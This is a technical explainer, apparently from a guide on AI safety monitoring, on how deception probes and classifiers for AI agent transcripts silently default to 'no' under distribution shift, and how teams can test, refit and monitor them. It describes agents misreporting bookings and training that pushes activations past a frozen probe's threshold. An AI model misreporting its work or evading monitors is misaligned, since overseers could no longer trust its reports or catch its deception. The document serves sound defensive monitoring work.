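Small samples make this test imprecise. With 30 deceptive and 30 honest transcripts, random scores give an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of samples, so a measured AUROC of 0.60 could come from random scores.

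The team should also compute the AUROC on the new transcripts alone. When David and colleagues held out each of their 29 datasets in turn, a small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets, but 0.747 when they pooled the scores from all the datasets. The pooled figure was lower because a given score did not mean the same thing in different datasets. Pooling can also inflate the AUROC. If most of the positives come from one source and most of the negatives from another, a probe can separate them by detecting the source.

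A good AUROC does not guarantee reliable verdicts either. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language models with updated versions. Across 18 comparisons, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

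### Blank and swapped activations

The team can also run a test that needs no labels. It replaces each transcript's activation with something uninformative and checks how much the score changes. The replacement could be the average activation over all 200 transcripts, an activation from a different transcript, or nothing. If the scores barely change, the classifier is responding only to what the transcripts have in common, or to nothing. If they change a lot but stay on one side of the threshold, the input does affect the score.

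Neither result shows whether the activations are informative about deception. Scores can vary with the destination or the length of the conversation, and scores that hardly vary may be correct if all 200 agents were equally honest. The test is more useful for activation oracles, because it can reveal an answer that comes from the question or from the oracle's general knowledge.

The choice of blank input matters, as it does when researchers calibrate language models with content-free text. An all-zero activation isolates a linear probe's bias, but many probes first subtract the average training activation from their input. An all-zero vector is a very unusual input for those probes. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles cannot take an all-zero vector because they divide the input vector by its length, which would be zero.

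Swapped activations also have to come from unrelated inputs. In one of Dingeto's controls, the probe's predictions for one document should have been no better than chance on the next row of the data, but they were right 16.3% of the time after correction for chance. Adjacent rows often came from the same document, so the swapped activation still held many of the right facts. The result fell to chance when the rows came from half the dataset away.

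### Refitting on new labels

To find out whether the activations contain the information, the team can train a new probe on labelled transcripts of the new kind and test it on other transcripts of that kind. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the activations contained the information and the old probe did not detect it.

Most published comparisons have found that retraining a probe on the shifted inputs recovers only part of its lost performance. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) tested linear probes on models that control robots. It compared three results in each setting: a probe trained and tested on familiar tasks, the same probe tested on altered tasks, and a new probe trained and tested on the altered tasks. For one of the quantities probed, the second result was the worst of the three in 96.6% of settings. Retraining helped in most cases but did not restore the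 original performance, so some of the information may have been lost or become harder for a linear probe to use.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks did badly, particularly on long answers, but probes trained and tested on the same dataset did well.

The information can also remain in the activations when the model itself changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning with small add-on weights cut a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 43% of cases, and that retraining the probe recovered most of the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how such a change can produce a constant verdict. Training a model against a frozen probe for harmful text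 left the activations for harmful and harmless text separable, but moved both groups in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The activations for harmful text ended up on the safe side of the probe's threshold.

A failed refit is harder to interpret than a successful one because the information may be absent, it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot use, or the team may have too few labels. The team can check for the last possibility by refitting with half the labels. If performance is still rising as labels are added, it is too early to conclude anything.

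### Stronger readers and fuller inputs

When a linear refit fails, the team can try a small neural network, activations from other layers or more tokens, or a language model given the full text. Each option widens the range of possible classifiers or gives them more information. Just moving to a later layer helped one of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles.

If every reader the team tries fails to find the label in the activations, that shows only that those readers can't find it, and another might. If the label seems absent from the activations but a language model can get it from the text, the target model may have encoded the text without working out the answer. A powerful enough reader could still work it out from the activations, just as a cryptographer could decrypt a message.

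An experiment can be designed to guarantee that an input lacks certain information. Dingeto trained small language models on stories assembled from a template and recorded an activation in the middle of each story. The details that followed were chosen at random, so the activation could not contain them. A second model, trained to describe the activations in words, still produced claims about these details. Of 800 claims, 698 were false, close to the 700 expected from guessing among eight equally likely values. A reader of the descriptions who did not know how the stories were made could not have told these guesses from real findings.

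### How a refitted probe can seem to succeed

A new probe can score well without detecting deception. With 200 transcripts and 4,096 weights, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss, so only its performance on held-out transcripts is evidence that it detects deception. Related transcripts also have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. If the honest version of a customer's booking is in the training set and the deceptive version is in the test set, the probe may respond to the customer's details instead of the deception.

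Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of a probe's success could come from its own capacity to memorise. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

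| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it can also learn almost any labelling of the words. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the network improved its selectivity while barely reducing its accuracy.

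A probe's score on a control task reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify each word. The task's random labels depend on word identity, which activations contain, so a high score is not always due to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% on such a task, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself.

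For transcripts, the more pressing risk is usually that the probe relies on a shortcut such as length. Suppose the team has 100 long transcripts, of which 80 are deceptive, and 100 short ones, of which 20 are. A probe that detects only length has an AUROC of 0.80. To test this score, the team might shuffle the labels many times and compute the AUROC each time. Shuffling all the labels together gives about 0.5, so 0.80 looks impressive. But if the team shuffles only among transcripts of similar length, 80 of the long ones are still labeled deceptive each time, and the probe still scores 0.80, so its original score is no evidence that it detects deception.

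*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in the same way. Its probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help when the researchers inserted them into another run. Earlier activations helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

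Such controls can change a study's conclusion. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of content classifiers, found that most of the apparent readings failed length-matched nulls or a control floor, and recorded them as unmeasured rather than negative.

"Unmeasured" is the right entry whenever nobody has shown that a classifier works on the kind of input in question, and it implies nothing about the transcript. A team needs evidence to record a "no" too, because a "no" means that the classifier tested for deception and would probably have flagged it if it were present.

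### When the data carry less information

A refitted probe may do worse on new data because the model represents them badly or because they are less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, separates these explanations with two reference points. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the target, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

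U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where R² is the proportion of the target's variation that the probe predicts, and the floor and ceiling are on the same scale.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. Each study came with its result and its sampling error. The true effects also varied between studies by an unknown amount, which the model had to infer to weight the studies properly. Probes looked for that amount and for the total precision of the studies. In the shifted data, sampling error dominated. Because Garg had written the program that generated the data, the floors and ceilings could be computed exactly:

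| Target and data | Probe's R² | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total precision, familiar | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Total precision, shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 82% |
| Variation between studies, familiar | 0.64 | 0 | 0.76 | 84% |
| Variation between studies, shifted | 0.34 | 0 | 0.40 | 85% |

For total precision under the shift, for example, U = (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82. The probe scores and the ceilings both fell a great deal. The activations still held about the same share of what could be inferred from the inputs, so the probe scores fell because the inputs contained less information.

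The error of the model's own estimates rose 12- to 15-fold from familiar to shifted data. On familiar data, it was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimate that uses the true variation between studies, but on the shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimate's error. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the model never receives the true variation. Garg did not compute the best estimate possible without it, so we can't rule out that the model also made poorer use of information still in its activations.

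Headroom can disappear because the ceiling falls or because the floor rises. The ceiling fell here because the evidence stopped revealing the hidden quantity. In the travel example, it would fall if the transcripts left out the booking system's replies, because no reader could then tell a real booking from an invented one. The floor rises when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, so that simple features predict it.

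For published probes on language models, Garg computed floors with a text classifier that uses short strings of characters or words. On comparisons between numbers, the wording alone predicts the truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so training and testing Marks and Tegmark's probes for true statements there shows little. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the probes reached 0.97, while the text classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance. The ceiling for these probes is unknown, and Garg sets it to 1. In general, underestimating the ceiling or floor makes U look better than it is.

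### Drift and removal

Dingeto's small story models show that a probe can fail when the information it reads has moved but is still present. Probes fitted to a model at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and they also failed on models trained from a different random start. Dingeto ran the same texts through both versions of the model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix A and adds a vector c. Translating the new activations with this map restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases, without any labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

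The reason it can work is visible in the score formula. Applied to a translated activation, the old probe's score is

w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. This is just another linear probe on the new activation h. If an affine map can restore the old probe, the new activations must still contain linearly usable information. Conversely, if no linear probe works on the new activations, no affine map can help.

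That second situation arose when Dingeto trained a model to move its activations closer to a reconstruction of them from a written description. The description left out many details, and training gradually removed those details from the activations. Newly trained probes also failed, even though the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. The experiment shows only that linear probes could not recover it, but training toward a reconstruction that lacks those details is a good reason to believe the broader claim.

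Duan found that label-free maps repaired all 111 cases that needed repair in two larger models, which suggests drift there too. However, the criterion was lenient. Shire and Kim report that a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

Fitting such a map requires running the same text through two versions of a model. The team with the travel transcripts has only one model and a new kind of text, so it has no natural pairs and needs labels.

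### From a constant "no" to a conclusion

Suppose the team collects 30 travel transcripts in which the agent demonstrably misreported a booking and 30 in which the report was accurate, and the deployed probe flags none of the 60. The probe's sensitivity is then probably below 10%, and the team can learn almost nothing from the original 200 verdicts.

The AUROC on these 60 transcripts is 0.58, which is within the range expected by chance, so a new threshold is unlikely to help. Replacing each activation with the batch average changes the scores by only about 0.2, while the threshold is 3 points above them. The probe's "no" evidently depends on what all travel transcripts have in common.

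The team labels more transcripts until it has 100 of each kind and trains a new linear probe, putting all of each customer's bookings in either the training data or the test data. Its AUROC on held-out transcripts is 0.88. When the team repeats the whole procedure with labels shuffled among transcripts of similar length, the AUROC exceeds 0.66 only 5% of the time. The activations therefore contain the information, and the old probe did not use it.

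With a threshold that flags 5% of honest transcripts, the new probe detects about half of the deceptive ones. The team runs it on the original 200 transcripts and gets 16 flags, 7 of which the booking records confirm. Since the probe misses about half of the deceptive transcripts, perhaps another 7 remain among the other 184. The original verdict was therefore wrong for some transcripts, and the team had no evidence for it on the rest.

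If the new probe had reached only 0.55, the team would have tried other layers and a small neural network. Suppose these also failed, and a language model given the full transcript did no better than chance but succeeded once it had the booking records. The transcripts would then lack the needed information, so no change to the probe would help, and the team should collect the records.

The main patterns for a constant "no" are listed below. Whether a value counts as "high" or "near 0.5" depends partly on the sample size, and a refit succeeds only if it beats a suitable null on held-out transcripts.

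| Known positives flagged | AUROC on new inputs | Further readers | Most likely explanation | Entry for the original verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | High | Not needed | The classifier works on these inputs | "No", with its measured sensitivity |
| Few or none | High | Not needed | The threshold is in the wrong place | Unmeasured until a new threshold passes the controls |
| Few or none | Well below 0.5 | Linear refit succeeds | The old weights rank the inputs backwards | Unmeasured until a new probe has run |
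| Few or none | Near 0.5 | Linear refit succeeds | The old weights miss information that is present | Unmeasured until a new probe has run |
| Few or none | Near 0.5 | Only a nonlinear probe or another layer succeeds | The information is in a form or place the old probe could not use | Unmeasured until the better reader has run |
| Few or none | Near 0.5 | Only a reader with the full text succeeds | The activations hold nothing that the probes tried can use | Unmeasured from activations; judge the text |
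| Few or none | Near 0.5 | All fail, even with the full text | The input may lack the information, or every reader tried is too weak | Unmeasured; collect other evidence |
| None available | Undefined | No labels to refit with | Any of the above | Unmeasured |

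## Choosing and monitoring the verdict a classifier falls back to

The repair in the travel example required new labels and a new probe. The next unfamiliar kind of transcript may produce a constant verdict again, and the team will have no labels for it when it arrives. The team can prepare by choosing in advance which verdict the classifier returns when an input contains no signal it can use, and by monitoring for signs that the classifier has started falling back to that verdict.

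### Training a model to abstain

In 2023, Kang and colleagues suggested that developers could design the fallback. If a network reverts to its optimal constant solution (OCS) on unfamiliar inputs, developers can choose a training objective whose OCS leads to a cautious action. In their example, a network either names the class of a CIFAR10 photograph or abstains. The reward is +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The researchers used squared error to train the network to predict each action's reward, and the network then took the action with the highest prediction.

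With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class without looking at the photograph is right one time in ten. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that has fully reverted abstains, and it should start abstaining long before that point. Suppose its predicted reward for the right class is +1 on a familiar photograph and slides towards −3.5 as the evidence fades. The prediction falls below zero once 22% of the evidence is gone. With a penalty of −1 instead of −4, the prediction would slide towards −0.8, and the network would keep naming classes until 56% of the evidence was gone.

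Kang and colleagues compared this model with a standard classifier and an "oracle" on four image datasets. The standard classifier learned only to predict the correct class, and abstaining is never the correct class, so its OCS is never to abstain. The oracle was a classifier whose confidence they had adjusted using the unfamiliar test data. Choosing a class that has probability p of being right gives an average reward of 5p − 4, so the oracle should abstain whenever its highest probability is below 0.8.

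The standard classifier, the reward model and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar photographs. As the photographs became less familiar, the reward model and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. The reward model's lead over the standard classifier grew, and it was large compared with the gap between the reward model and the oracle. These results appear only in graphs, without exact figures.

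The comparison is a little unfair to the standard classifier. If it reverts, its confidence falls towards 0.1, so abstaining below 0.8 would make it cautious too. The experiment did not include this rule, which would be the oracle without its adjustment. The researchers think their method is probably no better than the best existing ones, and they cannot yet predict when or how far a network will revert. Inputs that push predictions away from the OCS, as their adversarial digits did, would presumably also push a reward model away from abstaining.

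A yes-or-no monitor needs different rewards, because positives are usually rare. Suppose 10% of training examples are positive and the rewards are still +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always answering "yes" then earns an average of −3.5, while always answering "no" earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5. A reward model that reverts to these averages would therefore answer "no" instead of abstaining. To make abstention the default, the penalty for a missed positive must exceed 9 times the reward for a correct "no", or 19 times if only 5% of training examples are positive.

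For a language model that answers in words, a developer can offer "cannot tell" as a third answer in the prompt. The prompt for MedGemma instead gave "absent" and "cannot tell" the same label.

### Class weights and the default

Developers who want only "yes" and "no" can move the default with class weights, which multiply the loss on examples of one class. If positives have weight w and make up a share q of the training data, the average loss of a constant prediction p is

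−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

The weight multiplies the odds of the constant prediction by w, which adds ln w to its score. With 10% positives:

| Weight on positives | Constant prediction | Constant score | Default verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | No |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | Tie |
| 81 | 0.9 | +2.2 | Yes |

The weight also changes the verdicts on familiar inputs. A classifier that fits its weighted training data well raises all its scores by about ln w. With a weight of 81, it answers "yes" to any familiar transcript with more than a 1 in 82 chance of being deceptive. If this raises too many alarms, the team might increase the threshold by ln 81, or about 4.4. But the default score of 2.2 is then below the threshold, so the default verdict is "no" again. Because weights and thresholds cancel in this way, the team needs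 a separate check for unfamiliar inputs if it wants a different policy for them.

This helps only if the classifier reverts to its default on unfamiliar inputs. A shift shared by unfamiliar transcripts also moves a linear probe's scores. If the weights put the default at +2.2 and the shift lowers every score by 5, the scores centre on −2.8 and the probe answers "no" instead of the intended "yes". The fitting method can also change which verdict the classifier leans towards, as it did in Schwarz's tests. A team that relies on a particular default should therefore check it on several kinds of unfamiliar input.

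### What each default costs

Suppose a monitor processes 10,000 transcripts a day. Of these, 500 are of a new kind that it no longer responds to, and 5 of those 500 are deceptive. It raises 95 flags on the other 9,500 transcripts, and the reviewers have time to read 100.

If the default is "no", the monitor misses 5 deceptive transcripts every day. The number of flags stays at 95, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

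If the default is "yes", the number of flags jumps to 595, which at least makes the failure obvious on the first day. The reviewers can now read only about one in six flags, so on average they find fewer than one of the 5 new deceptive transcripts and miss five-sixths of the genuine cases they used to catch among the familiar transcripts.

With unlimited reviewers, the choice of default would depend only on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. For a transcript with probability p of being deceptive, "yes" is the better answer when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If p is 1%, a miss has to be more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm for "yes" to be better. That may be true for a monitor that checks for help with weapons, but probably not for one that checks for misreported hotel bookings.

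A monitor that abstains can put the 500 transcripts in a separate queue, marked "unmeasured". The reviewers keep reading the 95 ordinary flags, and the team can label a sample from the queue to find out whether the classifier needs a new threshold or a new probe.

### Resetting the threshold

If the scores still rank the new transcripts well, the team can keep the probe and move its threshold. To set the false-alarm rate, it needs only honest examples, which are easier to find when most transcripts are honest. With 100 of them, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives an expected false-alarm rate of about 5%, though the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. For a target of 1%, the threshold would be the highest score, and the actual rate could be as high as 3%. The team still needs deceptive examples to find out how many the new threshold catches.

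Without labels, the scores can be centred by putting the threshold at the median of the new batch, but then half of the batch gets a "yes" however many true positives it contains. If 1% of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, at least 490 of the 500 flags are false alarms. Batch calibration of language models has the same weakness when one answer is much more common than the other.

A better method assumes that most of the batch is honest and uses the median to locate the honest scores. In the earlier example, the threshold was two standard deviations above the average honest score on familiar transcripts. The team can restore that distance by estimating the standard deviation from the middle half of the new scores and placing the threshold two of these above the new median. The table applies each threshold to the three kinds of shift from that example, with 10 deceptive transcripts among 1,000:

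| What happened to the scores | Old threshold | Threshold at the median | Threshold two standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fell by 5 | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 10 caught, 490 false alarms | 10 caught, 21 false alarms |
| Shrank to a tenth, then fell by 1 | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 10 caught, 490 false alarms | 10 caught, 21 false alarms |
| Lost their ranking | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 5 caught, 495 false alarms | 0 caught, 23 false alarms |

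The method works in the first two rows but is dangerous in the last. There, the monitor again flags about 2% of transcripts, as it did on familiar data, but its flags are now random. The new threshold has removed the abnormal flag rate that might have alerted the team. The method also fails if deception is common. When half of the batch is deceptive, the median and the estimated standard deviation both rise, and after a fall of 5 the threshold would catch almost nothing.

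### Signs of a default without labels

The share of each verdict is easy to track, but it reveals a constant "yes" much sooner than a constant "no". If a working monitor flags 1% of transcripts, the chance of three flags in a row is one in a million, while the chance of a run without flags falls below 5% only after about 300 transcripts. The team should also track the verdicts separately for each kind of transcript. In the example with 10,000 transcripts a day, a default of "no" on the new kind would lower the overall share of flags only from about 1% to 0.95%, which is well within ordinary daily variation.

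The average and spread of the scores provide more information than the verdicts. The average moves when all the scores shift together, and the spread shrinks when the evidence weakens. Neither shows whether the scores still rank inputs correctly.

The team can also measure how far new activations are from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the training average, using the standard deviation in each direction as the unit. If the training activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 5 along the first is only half a standard deviation, while a shift of 1 along the second is 10 standard deviations. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred training examples, the team can't estimate most of these standard deviations without simplifying assumptions.

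Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are also unreliable. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared eight methods that use an image classifier's outputs, across eight combinations of dataset and network. At a true-positive rate of 95%, even the best method for each combination had a false-positive rate between 34% and 55%.

Results for one network often did not carry over to another. A method called SCALE had an AUROC of 0.90 on one network trained on ImageNet and 0.59 on another. SCALE multiplies a whole activation vector by a factor that depends on how much of the vector's total comes from its largest entries. Its justification depends on activations having a higher average, relative to their spread, on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found the opposite in three of the four standard set-ups they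 checked. The factor also loses its meaning when activations can be negative, as in language models.

Guglielmo and Masana propose a method that avoids both problems. They sort the entries of each familiar input's activation by size and average the sorted lists into a reference profile. For a new input, they replace the largest entry with the largest in the profile, the next largest with the next, and so on. With a profile of (3, 2, 1), the activation (0.5, 9, 4) becomes (1, 3, 2). They then run the rest of the classifier on the altered activation and compute the unfamiliarity score from its outputs. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90 in all eight combinations, but all of them used images.

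Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify which inputs a probe misclassifies, because a shift orthogonal to the probe's weights can make an input unfamiliar without changing its score.

### Feature collapse and prediction collapse

A prior-fitted network (PFN), such as TabPFN, takes a table of labelled rows and some new rows, and predicts the new labels in one pass. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered the model's accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Monitoring the distance to the nearest training examples flagged an average of 86% of harmful shifts, but also flagged 86% of harmless ones.

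They also describe how predictions can become constant through a mechanism other than shrinking features. An attention layer builds the features of a new row as a weighted average over the labelled rows, with larger weights for more similar rows. If the similarities to three labelled rows are 5, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. If they are 0.1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. A row that resembles none of the labelled rows therefore gets roughly the average of them all. Every such row gets nearly the same features (feature collapse) and so nearly the same prediction (prediction collapse). It does not follow that this prediction equals the OCS.

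The proof covers a single attention layer and data that hardly overlap with the labelled rows. In real PFNs with many layers, the features moved closer together but did not merge. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced a whole batch of familiar rows with very unfamiliar ones, from a dataset on forest cover, the features' average distance from their mean fell by a factor of 2.1 in TabPFN and 1.5 in a similar model, TabICL. For a milder shift in bird photographs, it fell by 19% in TabPFN and 10% in TabICL.

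Their monitor has a signal for each kind of collapse:

- **Anchor loss**, for the features. The team keeps a set of familiar rows with known labels, the anchor. It briefly fine-tunes the model's last layers to stay correct on the anchor while disagreeing with the model's own predictions on the new batch. On a familiar batch these aims conflict, so the loss on the anchor stays high. On an unfamiliar batch they interfere less, and the loss falls. The monitor repeats this on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the new loss is below the lowest 5% of the results.
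- **Confidence drop**, for the predictions. This is the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on familiar rows, minus the average of its highest probability on the new rows. If the model averages 0.9 on familiar rows and collapses to a constant prediction with a confidence of 0.6, the drop is 0.3.

The main method uses only the anchor loss. In an extension, the alarm sounds only if both signals indicate a problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested the extension with TabPFN on seven harmless and eight harmful shifts. The figures for confidence alone are averages of their results for each dataset:

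| Alarm condition | Correctly silent on harmless shifts | Correct alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

Adding the confidence drop prevented many false alarms and reduced detection only slightly. But the confidence drop alone did 20 percentage points better than the combination on harmful shifts and only slightly worse on harmless ones. The main benefit of the anchor loss is that it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 7% when the new batch comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones. The measured rate averaged between 6% and 7%. Requiring a confidence drop as well can only lower that rate.

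Under certain assumptions, the drop in confidence approximately equals the loss of accuracy. The new batch must be a mixture of familiar rows and rows so unfamiliar that the model gives them all the same prediction. The model's confidence must match its accuracy on the familiar rows. Its confidence in the constant prediction must also match how often that prediction is right on the unfamiliar rows, which is impossible to check without labels. Finally, the unfamiliar rows must not all have the same label, as they would in a batch of 200 honest transcripts.

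The condition on the constant prediction is a serious problem for monitors of rare events. If 1% of a classifier's training examples are positive and it reverts to the OCS, it predicts "no" with 99% confidence. If its confidence on familiar inputs averaged 98%, a monitor that looks for drops in confidence won't raise an alarm, even if a third of the new inputs are positive. A classifier with balanced training data would revert to 50% confidence, which is easy to notice, so the choice of default also determines how easily a monitor can detect a loss of evidence.

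Monitors that don't use labels cannot detect some failures. Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels of test rows without changing their contents, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the anchor loss distinguished these batches no better than it distinguished unaltered ones. No other label-free monitor could have done better, because the inputs and the model's outputs had not changed.

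### When a constant verdict is correct

A monitor that always outputs "no" is less accurate when deception is more common. If the share of deceptive transcripts rises from 5% to 30%, its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, even though it still outputs "no" every time.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example from census data. A model predicts whether a person has a high income, and the new rows are all women, who are less likely to have one. Always answering "low income" would be right more often for them than for the original population. The model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the researchers suggest elsewhere that predictions do not collapse to a constant answer under harmless shifts like this one. The new rows may simply have been easier to classify.

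A change in the true rate can also set off a monitor when the classifier is still about as accurate as before. When the researchers changed the mix of classes in a batch but kept the rows within each class typical, accuracy barely changed, but the anchor loss still distinguished these batches from ordinary ones on seven of ten datasets, with AUROCs of at least 0.92.

If deception disappears, the share of transcripts that a working monitor flags should fall to its false-alarm rate, not to zero. If the false alarms disappear too, the classifier has probably stopped responding, or its false-alarm rate has changed on the new transcripts. Control transcripts with known answers can show which has happened, whatever the true rate of deception is.
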